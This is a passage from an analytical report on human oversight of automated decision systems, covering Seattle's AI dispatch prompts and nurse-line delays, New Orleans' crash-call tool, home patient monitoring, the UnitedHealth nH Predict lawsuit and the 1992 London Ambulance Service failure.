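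Telling these situations apart would require data on how many transferred callers turned out to need an ambulance, how long it took to arrive, and what condition they were in when it did. In May 2026, the department had no measures to share that showed whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers. In September, officials told the council that the University of Washington was evaluating the program, but gave no details. An evaluation that looked only at whether dispatchers and the software agreed would miss the part of the process that harmed Hogan.

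Sayre had also hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he said at a 2025 symposium that this hadn't happened. If one dispatcher transfers 10 of every 100 callers and another transfers 30, a 32 per cent increase for both would bring them to about 13 and 40, which would widen the gap.

This result is disappointing for the department, and it means that a caller's chance of going to the nurse line still depends partly on who answers. But it is also some of the best available evidence that dispatchers still use their own judgement. If they all handled a similar mix of calls and simply obeyed the messages, their rates should have moved closer together, and they didn't.

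Sayre told the symposium that the next step was to turn the system on for higher-acuity calls, which come from more seriously ill people. The AI had already moved from checking finished calls to sending prompts during live ones. Mistakes would be more dangerous on higher-acuity calls, and the department would be extending the system without published results from the safer use.

### Which technologies the city reviewed

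Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires the city to review technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. EU law treats software that sorts emergency calls as high-risk, but in Seattle much of the argument has been about whether the ordinance applies. The city has reviewed four fire department technologies in very different ways.

| Technology | What it does | Review |
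|---|---|---|
| Dispatch software | Recommends which type of unit to send | The city auditor published a review of it as a surveillance technology in 2022 |
| Live prompts | Suggest transferring a caller to the nurse line | A city officer raised concerns in 2019, but the city held no public review and no review under the ordinance |
| Drones | Would send live video from an incident | In 2026 the department drafted a surveillance impact report and invited public comments |
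| Note-taking app | Transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients | The city published a privacy and AI impact assessment in 2026 |

*Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia, 2022), the auditor's report, describes dispatch software that recommends units to dispatchers based on the caller's reported problem and location. Corti's program also uses what the caller says to recommend a response, but it analyses the live conversation as well, which seems a stronger reason for a surveillance review.

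The department proposed up to three drones, with no recording, and estimated that it would have used them 2,589 times in 2025. It held four information sessions about them and published a summary in eight languages. Yet Corti's program, which listens to all medical calls, had been running for more than two years before The Seattle Times revealed it to the public.

A possible legal explanation is that officials regarded the prompts only as help for dispatchers, since, as Constantin observes, the ordinance doesn't explicitly distinguish surveillance from decision support. The city had also long recorded 911 calls. But the dispatch software supports decisions too, and it still went through the process. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, told The Seattle Times that he didn't know how the department could avoid a review.

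A surveillance review might still have overlooked the most serious problem, which was a missing time standard in an ambulance contract that the department had changed a year earlier. The review would have covered what the software does with callers' voices and whether it treats some groups unfairly, so a reviewer would have had no particular reason to read the contract.

The note-taking app, Corti Assistant, is a different product from the one that sends prompts. The Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026), dated 31 August, covers a trial of the app that was due to start that month and last at least six months. The app transcribes what the crew and the patient say. A crew member corrects the transcript, a language model picks out the medically relevant facts, and the crew member checks these before pasting them into ESO, the patient records software.

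The assessment records that "no integrations are in scope", so a person has to move the text from one program to the other and has a chance to stop an error. But AMR and the city's hospitals also use ESO, so an error that person misses can still reach them. The assessment counts the two checks as two "humans in the loop" components, even though the same crew member may do both. If she misheard a drug's name the first time, she will probably accept it the second time.

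Crews are supposed to tell patients about the note-taking app before switching it on, and patients can refuse it. The city did not warn 911 callers about the live prompts or let them decline, even though that software may affect whether a crew comes promptly.

### The warning from 2019

In November 2026, several websites reported that the Seattle fire department had ignored an early warning about AI. Daniel Beekman wrote the original report for The Seattle Times, and The Daily Chronicle reprinted it on 5 November as *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). In 2019, a technology officer in the city government had told the department that experimenting with AI on medical calls would pose equity risks. She recommended ways to reduce them, including a plan to share details with the public, but her recommendations apparently had almost no effect.

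FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) says she warned about bias based on accents, disabilities and race. Software that understands some accents less well may miss words that show a call is serious. Suppose it wrongly recommends the nurse line for 4 per cent of 900 callers and for 12 per cent of another 100, whose accent it handles badly. That is 36 mistakes in the first group and 12 in the second, or 4.8 per cent overall. Someone who saw only the overall rate would not know that the second group's rate was two and a half times as high.

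The dispatcher hears the caller and may notice what the software missed. But she may also find the accent difficult, and could then accept a confident message on the screen. Nobody has published figures showing which happens in Seattle, so the warning describes a plausible risk but doesn't prove that any caller was harmed.

Experts have called on the department to suspend the prompts until it completes a public evaluation. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary made partly with AI, adds that the university's medical system is evaluating the prompts but has given no results or date, which fits what officials told the council in September. It also says that the mayor's office has promised an update on all of the city's AI in early 2027. This claim deserves more caution, since NewsBreak warns that its AI tools can make mistakes.

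Suspending the prompts would be easy because they only advise, and dispatchers worked without them until December 2023. But if the prompts are mostly right, suspending them would send more ambulances to people who don't need one. The department could also run a randomised trial like Copenhagen's, but to learn how long patients waited, someone would have to start timing the ambulances that nurses order.

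### New Orleans and the calls about one crash

The Orleans Parish Communications District (OPCD) runs 911 in New Orleans. Its statement *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) describes a tool OPCD has used since the fall of 2023 for a single purpose. A car crash on a busy street can bring in many calls, and each one occupies an operator even if it adds no new information.

The tool combines the log of incidents, the location of the incoming call and the status of the operators. It answers only if the centre has already logged a crash and notified responders, the new call comes from within 200 metres of that crash, and every operator is busy. It then tells the caller that they have reached 911 and asks whether they are calling about the accident at that location.

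If the caller says anything other than "yes", in any language, the tool returns them to the queue for a human operator. It tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the accident, and asks them to stay on the line if they were in the crash or have more information. Otherwise, it tells them, they may hang up. OPCD still logs and records the call.

Suppose four operators are on duty, each call takes a minute, and 12 people are waiting to report the same crash when someone calls about a cardiac arrest. Four calls finish each minute, so that caller waits about three minutes. If the tool leads ten of the 12 to hang up, an operator can answer within a minute, and the two minutes saved are a very large gain for a patient whose heart has stopped.

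This is also a good example of a safe default. The tool acts only when several conditions are true, and if it can't interpret what the caller says, the call goes to a person. The father in the invented example would have been much better off with a rule like this, because any doubt about his indigestion would have gone to someone who could ask more questions.

The default isn't quite as good as an immediate answer, because all the operators are busy when the caller returns to the queue. OPCD doesn't say in its statement whether the caller keeps their original place, or how long the tool stays active after a crash. The duration matters because most nearby calls will probably still be about the crash ten minutes later, but after two hours many may be about something else.

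The most likely serious error is that a caller says yes when they should say no. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers nearly 13 hectares, enough for two crashes at once. A bystander who sees the second crash and doesn't know the street names may think the tool is asking about that crash, say yes, and hang up. If five bystanders call about the second crash and each independently has an even chance of making this mistake, the chance that all five make it is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. The real chance would be higher because they all hear the same question and see the same street.

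Phone locations are also slightly uncertain, so a caller 230 metres away might appear inside the circle. This alone does little harm, because the caller can still say no.

### Twenty seconds on Bourbon Street

The tool depends most on an accurate incident log. On 1 January 2025, a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans, killing 14 people. The call centre classed the attack as a hit-and-run for roughly 20 seconds.

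Hit-and-run was an understandable first classification, since early callers would have described a vehicle hitting people and driving on. But it could also have activated the tool. If the software counts a hit-and-run as a crash and responders had already been notified, callers within 200 metres might have been asked about an accident as soon as all the operators were busy. Someone who had seen only the truck might have said yes and hung up.

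OPCD doesn't discuss the attack in its statement, and the 20 seconds don't show that the tool answered anyone. Responders may not have been notified before the classification changed. Anyone who saw a deliberate attack would also have had good reason to say it was no accident, or to stay on the line with more information. The tool should have stopped taking calls about the attack once the centre changed the classification, since OPCD says it uses the tool only for car crashes.

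The episode shows that whoever classifies an incident also switches the tool on or off, perhaps without thinking about it. An operator who chooses "hit-and-run" is trying to describe what happened so that the right responders go, but the choice can also determine whether the next caller speaks to a person. An error that lasts 20 seconds would normally be trivial, but many people may call in that time.

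### How the newspaper got it wrong

On 7 August 2026, OPCD staff saw a Shreveport Times article headlined "New Orleans will use AI to answer 911 calls instead of a human." OPCD replied that the tool handled one category of call and had not replaced anyone. It also complained that the reporter had never contacted the agency, and that bloggers and national outlets had repeated the story.

On 10 August, editors at the paper's parent company changed the headline to say that New Orleans was "hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies". An editor's note then admitted that the original "did not meet our editorial standards" and apologised for any distress. OPCD's *Shreveport Times apologizes for incorrect story on AI & New Orleans 911* (2026) reproduces both headlines and the note.

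Even the new headline doesn't quite fit OPCD's account, because it suggests that the city hopes to benefit from a future project, while OPCD says it has used the tool for nearly three years. The original headline made the same mistake with "will use". It also misstated the rule's crucial feature by suggesting that AI would answer calls in general. The tool answers only if no human operator is free, and it hands back anyone who doesn't confirm the crash.

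OPCD has good reason to be annoyed, but it could have prevented some of the confusion by publicly describing the rule in 2023, which would have given reporters something to check. Seattle's fire department made a similar mistake by not telling callers that it used AI. After the newspaper asked questions, the department's assistant chief said it would be open about its use of AI from then on.

### Who controls each rule

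Questions about Seattle's two rules need separate answers. One rule covers when the software prompts a dispatcher, and the other covers how AMR handles ambulances that nurses order.

| | Seattle's prompts | Seattle's nurse-ordered ambulances | New Orleans crash calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the rule? | The fire department and Corti | The fire department and AMR, in the 2022 contract change | OPCD, as far as its statement shows |
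| Who can change it? | Probably the fire department, with Corti's help | The department and AMR together | OPCD |
| Who sees its errors? | Dispatchers see some doubtful prompts, but may never learn what happened to the patient | AMR | OPCD's compliance team |

The prompts are probably the easier of Seattle's two rules to change, because the department could presumably tell dispatchers to ignore them at any time. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year, but officials couldn't describe their current contracts with the company to The Seattle Times, so it isn't clear what they could require it to change. Nobody has said publicly who chose how readily the software recommends a transfer.

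Changing the nurse line would be harder. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before the contract expires. Kettle wants the city to track the waits and to consider setting time standards, as some other cities with nurse lines do. When Beekman asked Scoggins about changing the contract, he replied, "We haven't asked that question. We can ask that question." Beekman reports in *Seattle 911 nurse line faces scrutiny over ambulance delays, lack of oversight* that the mayor has also shown interest in the issue and that labour leaders have raised concerns.

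A contract, rather than software, clearly shifted effective authority from the city to its contractor. Residents still call the city and hold it responsible, but the city needs the contractor's consent to learn how long they wait. The prompts came later and gave dispatchers a reason to send more people down the same route.

The father's case differed from Seattle's in that separate organisations had approved the parts and nobody had approved the whole. In Seattle, the fire department agreed to both the exemption and the prompts, so it could have considered them together. That makes it much easier to say who should answer for the combination, even if no individual approved it.

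New Orleans has the simplest arrangement, since one agency, OPCD, apparently sets the rule, operates it and checks it. OPCD can shrink the circle or switch the tool off without a contractor's permission, unless its agreement with the supplier prevents this. The weakness is that OPCD checks its own work. It says its compliance team has "heavily audited" the tool, but its statement doesn't include the number of calls handled or mistakes found.

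Auditing these calls is also difficult, because a recording of someone who says yes and hangs up sounds the same whether they meant the first crash or a second one nearby. The auditors would have to look for other incidents within the same 200 metres that the centre logged late, then check whether an earlier caller had tried to report them.

### The limits of reports, statements and interviews

Most of what the public knows about Seattle's system comes from news reporting. Reporters found the contract exemption, got the department to correct the 50 per cent figure and prompted the council hearing. But reporters look for cases that went wrong, and Hogan's wait doesn't show how long people usually wait. They also can't recover times that the city didn't record.

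The number of articles about Seattle also makes the evidence look broader than it is. Most of the detail comes from one reporter, Beekman, whose work other outlets have reprinted or summarised. Counting each version as a separate confirmation would be the same error as programming a system to treat two alerts from one finger clip as independent. The council hearing is partly an exception, because officials spoke in public and KIRO 7 also covered it.

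Agency statements are the best source for how a rule is supposed to work, since the agency has the settings and outsiders usually don't. They are weaker evidence of what happens on a busy night. OPCD was defending itself against a false story, and Seattle's fire department was answering criticism from the council. Both statements may be accurate, but neither agency has released the records needed to check them.

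Interviews can reveal things that don't appear in a log, such as a dispatcher who stops reading prompts near the end of a shift, but they don't reliably show how common a problem is. In 2026, for example, researchers interviewed 25 US emergency medical clinicians. If 5 per cent of clinicians had met a particular problem, a random sample of 25 would include none of them 28 per cent of the time (0.95²⁵). Interviewees usually volunteer, so the sample may be less representative than a random one.

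People also can't describe errors they never found out about. A Seattle dispatcher who transfers a caller to Texas may not know that the ambulance took six hours, and a New Orleans operator won't remember a caller who hung up before reaching her.

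## Hospitals, home monitoring and health insurance

Seattle's dispatchers approve every transfer to the nurse line, but they can't control how long the caller then waits. Hospitals, home-monitoring services and health insurers also tend to put a person between a program's output and the patient, such as a nurse who reads an alert or a doctor who signs a refusal to pay. The value of that person's review depends on which cases reach them, how much time they have, and who can correct a mistake.

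### Monitoring patients at home

*From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* surveys research on home monitoring. Its researchers searched three databases for papers published from 2018 to April 2026 and found 516 records, or 448 without duplicates. Two researchers screened the records independently and mostly agreed (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 out of a possible 1). The team kept 93 papers on built or clearly specified systems and graded each system by how closely it connected a decision to an action.

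| Level | What the system does | Systems | No governance mechanism found, or too little information to tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Senses, predicts or passes on data without advising anyone | 4 | 1 |
| A1 | Analyses, alerts or recommends, while people keep authority over care | 67 | 20 (30%) |
| A2 | Proposes, prepares or triggers an action that a person must authorise or supervise | 14 | 1 (7%) |
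| A3 | Acts within set rules, without immediate confirmation by a person | 8 | 2 (25%) |

A governance mechanism could be human oversight, an override, an audit trail or a safety limit. Data protection alone didn't count, because a system can keep patients' data private and still act unsupervised.

According to the review, a system may have a safeguard that its paper doesn't report. For example, the engineers who built a prototype may have given nurses an override button without mentioning it in a conference paper. A reader therefore couldn't confirm safeguards for 20 of the 67 A1 systems, but the number that had none may be much lower. The low figure for A2 may also reflect better reporting, since it is hard to describe a system that waits for authorisation without explaining who gives it.

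The groups are also small, so these figures can't show that one level is safer than another. If the true share of papers without a confirmed safeguard were 30 per cent at A2, as at A1, a group of 14 would still include at most one such paper about 5 per cent of the time. At A3, one paper more or fewer would move the figure from 25 per cent to 38 or 13.

The evidence on actual use is more reassuring, because only four of the 93 systems had reached sustained everyday use, and all four were A1. They monitored cancer symptoms, heart failure, lung function after a transplant, and older people in assisted living. None of the 22 systems at A2 or A3 had got beyond a pilot. There has also been no steady move towards systems that act for themselves. A2 and A3 made up 26 per cent of the systems in 2018–2020, 14 per cent in 2021–2023 and 27 per cent after that.

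A service can make an A1 tool part of an A3 system without changing the tool. Suppose a clinic has a program that alerts a nurse when a heart patient gains two kilograms in three days. The clinic later connects the alert to its booking software, which cancels the patient's routine appointment and offers an urgent one. Each program does the same job as before, but together they now change a patient's care before the nurse has looked. The review grades whole systems, so it would presumably grade this combination A3 if a paper described it, although a paper about the monitoring program alone would still describe an A1 system.

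### Standing down an alert at the bedside

One system in the review links several devices around a patient's bed to prevent falls. Sensors in the bed and a thermal sensor detect that the patient intends to get up. A mobile robot then interacts with the patient, and a robotic arm can hand over an object so the patient doesn't have to reach for it. Related systems ask whether the patient needs help and can notify staff or relatives.

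In a chain like this, the patient may be the one who cancels the alert. That is reasonable for someone who wants a glass of water and can walk safely. But a patient who is confused after an operation may say she is fine and then fall. If the software treats her answer as final, she has cancelled help without understanding the risk, much as a caller in New Orleans might say yes about the wrong crash. The software could instead alert a nurse regardless of the patient's answer, but the nurse would then get more unnecessary alerts. The review describes how such systems work and doesn't assess whether they improve patients' health, so it can't show which rule prevents more falls.

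There is better evidence that warnings can help patients in hospital wards, including a study in which Columbia's CONCERN system shortened hospital stays. Even if warnings help on average, a hospital still has to decide who may cancel an alert, and the choice has drawbacks either way.

In the invented ward, the system pages an emergency team when a patient's score reaches 60. Suppose it sends 100 pages a month, 20 of them for patients who are really deteriorating. If each visit takes half an hour, the team spends 50 hours a month on visits. The hospital then lets a nurse check each alert for five minutes and cancel it if she thinks it is false. She passes on 18 of the 20 real alerts and 20 of the 80 false ones. The team now makes 38 visits, which take 19 hours, and the nurse spends a little over eight hours checking alerts. The hospital saves nearly 23 hours of staff time a month, but the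 team doesn't visit two patients who need it.

The risk to those two patients depends on how long the stand-down lasts. The program recalculates the score every 15 minutes, so it could raise the alarm again almost at once. Alerts that frequent would soon exasperate the nurse, and the hospital would probably mute repeats. If it mutes them for an hour, the nurse could soon get another alert about the two patients. If it mutes them for eight hours, one mistaken click at midnight blocks repeat alerts until 8 a.m. Whoever chooses the length of the mute therefore strongly affects how dangerous the nurse's mistakes are, and the nurse may not know the setting.

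### How nH Predict fits into a decision

A patient who leaves hospital after a fall or an operation may need weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation. In the US, many older people have Medicare Advantage plans, in which a private insurer provides the benefits of Medicare, the public insurance programme. The insurer reviews how long the patient needs to stay. naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, has managed these reviews for UnitedHealth's plans since July 2019, with the help of a program called nH Predict.

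*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the insurers, describes the lawsuit that patients' families brought in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. His insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

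In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken went into hospital in May 2022, that his records show the fractures, and that he had physical therapy in early July. It also admits that his plan did not cover the care he received after the denial, and states that appeals were submitted on his behalf. It disputes the allegation that an algorithm made the decision.

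UnitedHealth Group gives its own account of the process in *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). nH Predict uses data on similar patients to estimate how long someone will stay, how much function they may regain and what help they will need afterwards. A care coordinator, such as a nurse or physical therapist, uses the estimate to help choose a date to review the case. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either approves a longer stay or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor.

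According to UnitedHealth, coordinators may approve care, but only medical directors may deny it, and they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. If a medical director decides that the patient no longer qualifies, the patient gets a notice and coverage ends. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, gave a similar account in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, calling nH Predict a guide that helps families and providers plan care.

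On this account, a doctor has to make every denial, but the prediction could still affect the outcome by changing when reviews happen. Suppose a patient needs 30 days of care, and each review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending her coverage. If nH Predict estimates 10 days and the coordinator reviews the case weekly from then on, there are reviews on days 10, 17 and 24, and she has a 14 per cent chance of wrongly losing coverage. If the estimate is 20 days, there are reviews only on days 20 and 27, and the chance is just under 10 per cent.

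This effect disappears if the reviews never go wrong. An early review also makes sense for someone who may soon be well enough to go home. UnitedHealth adds that the coordinator, not the tool, is responsible for the schedule.

### The 1 per cent target

The more serious allegation is that managers set clinical employees a goal of keeping patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days that nH Predict projected. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* attributes this to internal documents reported by STAT, a health news outlet that investigated the algorithm before the lawsuit began. HEALTH CARE un-covered dates the target to 2023 and says that employees who missed it risked discipline.

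For one patient with a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. Nobody can predict recovery from a broken leg that precisely, so a target for each patient would amount to an instruction to follow the program.

An average would leave only slightly more room. Suppose a coordinator has ten patients, each with a predicted stay of 20 days, and the target allows her two extra days on the total of 200. If one patient develops an infection and needs five more days, she will miss the target, however good the reasons for the longer stay, unless the other nine leave a total of three days early.

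A coordinator can't deny care to meet the target, but she can refer more cases to a medical director. If the director decides independently, a patient who still qualifies will keep her coverage, and the referral will only have wasted some time. If the director usually goes along with referrals, the target strongly affects who keeps coverage. Much of the dispute therefore depends on how carefully medical directors review the cases referred to them.

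UnitedHealth says that naviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, or roughly 16 coordinators for each doctor. If every coordinator referred one case a day, a doctor working eight hours would have half an hour for each. With four referrals per coordinator, the doctor would have seven and a half minutes to read weeks of nursing and therapy notes. The number of referrals and the share that end in approval would therefore help show how closely doctors review cases.

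According to the company, coordinators stopped using nH Predict in May 2023 when reviewing prior authorisations, which are requests made before care begins. If denials in those reviews fell soon afterwards, the tool had probably influenced them, whereas no change would strengthen UnitedHealth's position. Other changes at the time could also have affected denials.

### What the 90 per cent figure measures

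The complaint in the nH Predict case alleges that about 90 per cent of the denials that patients appealed were reversed, and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the first figure is the source of the 90 per cent error rate that many posts about the case attribute to nH Predict.

At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has tested the other 9,980, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 per cent, if all of them were wrong. Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than average, so the true rate is likely to be below 90 per cent, but we can't tell from the appeals how far below.

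A reversal doesn't necessarily mean the program made a mistake, either. The doctor may have misread the records, or the family may have sent in new evidence with the appeal. The 90 per cent figure covers the whole process, from the prediction to the doctor's decision. That makes it less useful for judging nH Predict, but arguably more relevant to a patient, who loses coverage whichever part went wrong.

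The newsletter also cites a federal investigation of denied stays in skilled nursing facilities. When patients appealed, insurers eventually approved about 95 per cent of the stays, and 97 per cent where naviHealth had processed the request. The small gap suggests that high reversal rates are a problem across Medicare Advantage, including at insurers that use other tools or none.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. This is a good reason to investigate further, but the insurer brought in a new company, its staff and its software together, so the software's contribution can't be determined from the increase alone. Adding reviewers without new software might also have raised the denial rate.

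### Where the lawsuit stands

No court has decided whether nH Predict made decisions that belonged to doctors. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith implied in contracts (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The judge held that federal Medicare law displaced most of the dismissed claims.

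The remaining claims concern only whether UnitedHealth kept its promise, in its plan documents, that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. The court won't decide whether Lokken was medically entitled to more days. But the promise raises a version of the question about formal and effective authority, which is whether a doctor who signs a decision has made it if a program and a target have already shaped the case in front of her.

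In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce documents about the pay and performance of coordinators and medical directors, and about its internal AI review board. The court refused to make the company disclose the program's source code, data and rules.

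That may hurt the plaintiffs less than it sounds. The source code would show how the program arrived at 19 days, but training materials and performance reviews are much better evidence of what a coordinator thought would happen to her if the patient stayed for 25. The order also covers policies from 2017 onwards, so the plaintiffs can compare how naviHealth and UnitedHealth worked before and after July 2019.

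The court left open the main question, whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. UnitedHealth argued that one request rested on the "faulty premise" that it does, and the court replied that the parties could argue about that later.

The magistrate judge, Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class, which would let them sue on behalf of other patients. She expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. On 1 September, Elkins (2026), in *Scheduling Order*, extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence by a month and asked both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so the trial may also be delayed. Humana, another large insurer that used naviHealth, faces a similar lawsuit. Under the *Scheduling Order* (2025) in that case, the two sides are due to exchange arguments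 about class certification until 22 December 2026.

### Requests and approvals by software

According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, Medicare Advantage insurers made nearly 50 million prior authorisation decisions in 2023 and denied 3.2 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of the denials, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded. Nobody challenged the other 2.8 million or so. The volume of paperwork helps explain why a hospital would want software to write its requests and an insurer would want software to answer them.

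Accounts differ on how much insurers rely on AI to deny claims. In an interview with Paul for *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*, Jude Odu, a healthcare technology specialist who once worked in UnitedHealthcare's appeals and denials department, claimed in 2026 that insurers now leave denials "almost 100%" to AI. He gave no figures to support this. Odu knows the industry, but he is not a neutral observer, because he founded a company that uses AI to look for waste in health plans.

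UnitedHealth Group describes a very different process for care after a hospital stay. It says about 460 coordinators review prior authorisation requests and can approve them, but only a doctor can deny one. The company is a defendant describing one part of its own business, so its account doesn't refute Odu's claim about the industry, but it is more specific than anything he offers.

A doctor can sign a denial with little review of the claim. A lawsuit against Cigna, another insurer, alleges that a system called PxDx let the company's doctors deny claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, requiring a doctor to make each denial would have changed almost nothing, because doctors were already doing so.

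Human review could be hasty before AI too, so what matters for patients is how the new process compares with the old one as it actually worked. Odu recalls nurses and a medical director discussing a case for perhaps 30 seconds before the director denied it and moved on to the next file. That is better than one second, but it isn't enough time to read a patient's history.

Now suppose that both sides automate the exchange completely. In this invented example, a hospital's program reads patients' records and sends an insurer 1,000 requests for nursing care. The insurer's program handles them as follows:

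- It approves 750 requests that clearly meet the criteria.
- It refers 100 to a doctor, who approves 60 and denies 40.
- It returns 150 to the hospital's program for more information and closes any request that gets no reply within three days. Thirty of them close.

Seventy patients, or 7 per cent, didn't get approval, and no clinician at the insurer looked at 30 of their requests. A missing field in the hospital's record could have been enough to make one of those requests lapse. The insurer can still truthfully report that a doctor made every denial and that the denial rate was 4 per cent. Laws in some US states require a clinician to make denials, but a lapsed request may not count as a denial.

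The 750 quick approvals help patients who might otherwise have spent days in a hospital bed waiting for an answer. Because a mistaken denial can keep a patient from recovering, while a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money, it makes sense to let software approve requests but leave denials to people, as long as lapsed requests also go to a person.

The records themselves may also change, though more slowly. If the hospital's programmers adjust its software to favour wording that wins approval, requests will start to look alike, and the doctor who reviews the difficult ones will learn less about the patient from them. The insurer might respond by tightening its criteria, which would give the hospital another reason to adjust its wording.

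### What a human signature adds

The person who approves an output does a different job in each setting, and the consequences of a careless approval differ even more.

| | Home monitoring at A1 | Hospital alert with a nurse's check | Stay in a nursing facility, on UnitedHealth's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person can do | Start a change in care | Stop a team from coming | End the patient's coverage |
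| Likely result of approving carelessly | An unnecessary call or visit | A sick patient waits | The patient pays or leaves |
| What could correct the mistake | The nurse learns more when she calls | The next alert, unless the software has muted it | An appeal |
| Whom the person never sees | Patients who set off no alert | Patients below the threshold | Patients whom coordinators approve |

A nurse's signature adds the most human control in home monitoring, because nothing happens to the patient without it. But a short-staffed service can have excellent human control and still leave people without care, because its nurses are too busy to sign.

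When a nurse on the ward cancels an alert, she protects the team's time more than she protects that patient. This is worth doing, because a team that has spent all night on false alarms will be slower to reach a patient who needs help. But the hospital should know that letting nurses cancel alerts also means some real ones could be missed. It can limit the harm by keeping alerts muted only briefly.

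On paper, UnitedHealth's arrangement sends the right cases to a doctor. Coordinators can decide in a patient's favor on their own, but a doctor reviews every case in which a patient could lose coverage. That is better than the arrangement on the ward, where nobody reviews the patient who scores 58. If the doctor is wrong, however, it is up to a patient who is old and ill, or a family that may not know it can appeal, to get the mistake corrected.

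An insurer can check its doctors' decisions without waiting for appeals. It could choose 400 denials at random, including those nobody appealed, and give the full records to independent doctors who can't see the prediction or the original decision. This would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. Some wrongly denied patients might still benefit if the insurer then restored their coverage.

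## What official inquiries into failures found

Official inquiries have examined failures of connected systems in London's ambulance control room in 1992, in the US veterans' health service from 2020, and on Australia's emergency line in 2025.

### London's ambulances, 1992

In 1992, the London Ambulance Service received between 2,000 and 2,500 calls a day and handled them on paper. A call handler wrote down the details, a conveyor belt carried the form across the room, and one of three allocators, each responsible for part of London, chose an ambulance. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) describes this method as slow and prone to error, and the inquiry team found unanimous support for replacing it.

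The new system joined products from several suppliers:

- Call handlers typed the details into dispatch software from a small company called Systems Options, which also helped them find the address.
- Equipment from a second company, Datatrak, reported each ambulance's position.
- Crews pressed buttons on a mobile data terminal, from a third company, to report what stage of a job they had reached.
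- The dispatch software proposed the nearest ambulance listed as free. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call handler could accept the proposal, and the order went straight to the crew's terminal.

The system proposed which ambulance to send unless none could arrive within 11 minutes, in which case an allocator chose. This rule took most decisions away from the people with experience of making them. The call handler still had to accept each proposal, so a person kept formal authority. But the inquiry team noted that staff would need absolute confidence in the system, since "potential life and death judgements would be made by it", and that it would work less well if they regularly questioned its proposals.

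The design depended on nearly perfect information. Suppose the software compares the ten nearest ambulances, and each one's recorded position and status are correct 95 per cent of the time. All ten records are correct only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). A wrong record won't always change which ambulance the software proposes, but over hundreds of jobs a day it often will.

London's records went wrong for many ordinary reasons. Crews at a serious incident forgot to press a button, or took a different vehicle from the one they had logged on to. Radio signals failed in some streets, and the channels overloaded when shifts changed. An error in a formula that Datatrak had given Systems Options caused the software to fail to identify every 53rd vehicle in the fleet, and nobody corrected it until October 1992.

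For months, these errors did limited damage because the service used the software alongside paper. Allocators could update a vehicle's status by hand and override a bad proposal. At 7 a.m. on 26 October, managers removed the paper and told staff to use only the ambulances that the software proposed. They also rearranged the room, separated the allocators from the radio operators, ran London as one area instead of three, and asked for as little voice contact with crews as possible.

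### How the errors multiplied

The system worked while the morning was quiet. As calls increased, so did the number of wrong ambulance positions and statuses, and the software sent two ambulances to one patient or failed to send the closest one. Because some ambulances were wrongly listed as busy, the software had fewer to choose from and proposed ones further away. Calculating longer journeys also took more processing time.

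Whenever a crew's reports didn't fit the expected sequence, the software produced an exception message for someone to resolve. Unresolved messages led to more messages. The lists grew until older entries scrolled off the top of the screen, including some about patients who still had no ambulance. At one point staff cleared the exception queue to speed up the computers, which probably left even more patients without an ambulance.

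People who were still waiting rang again, which left call handlers less time for new emergencies, and the average ringing time peaked at about ten minutes. Each delay created work that caused further delays, a pattern that closely fits Perrow's theory of interactive complexity.

The service carried fewer patients on the two days than the daily average for October, although managers had suggested that the days were unusually busy. After the inquiry team adjusted for repeat calls, the number of calls was only 6 per cent above average. Delays in the system caused much of the extra demand.

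The limit on voice contact had a similarly misleading effect. With less radio traffic, more orders reached the crews' terminals, but many of the orders were wrong, and crews and control staff could no longer correct them by talking to each other. The system would have appeared to be improving if judged only by successful deliveries.

### What the inquiry said about control staff

The inquiry team found that control staff had so little confidence in the computer that they expected it to fail. Many had trained long before the system went live and had forgotten part of what they learned. Control staff and ambulance crews had also trained separately, so neither group fully understood the other's work.

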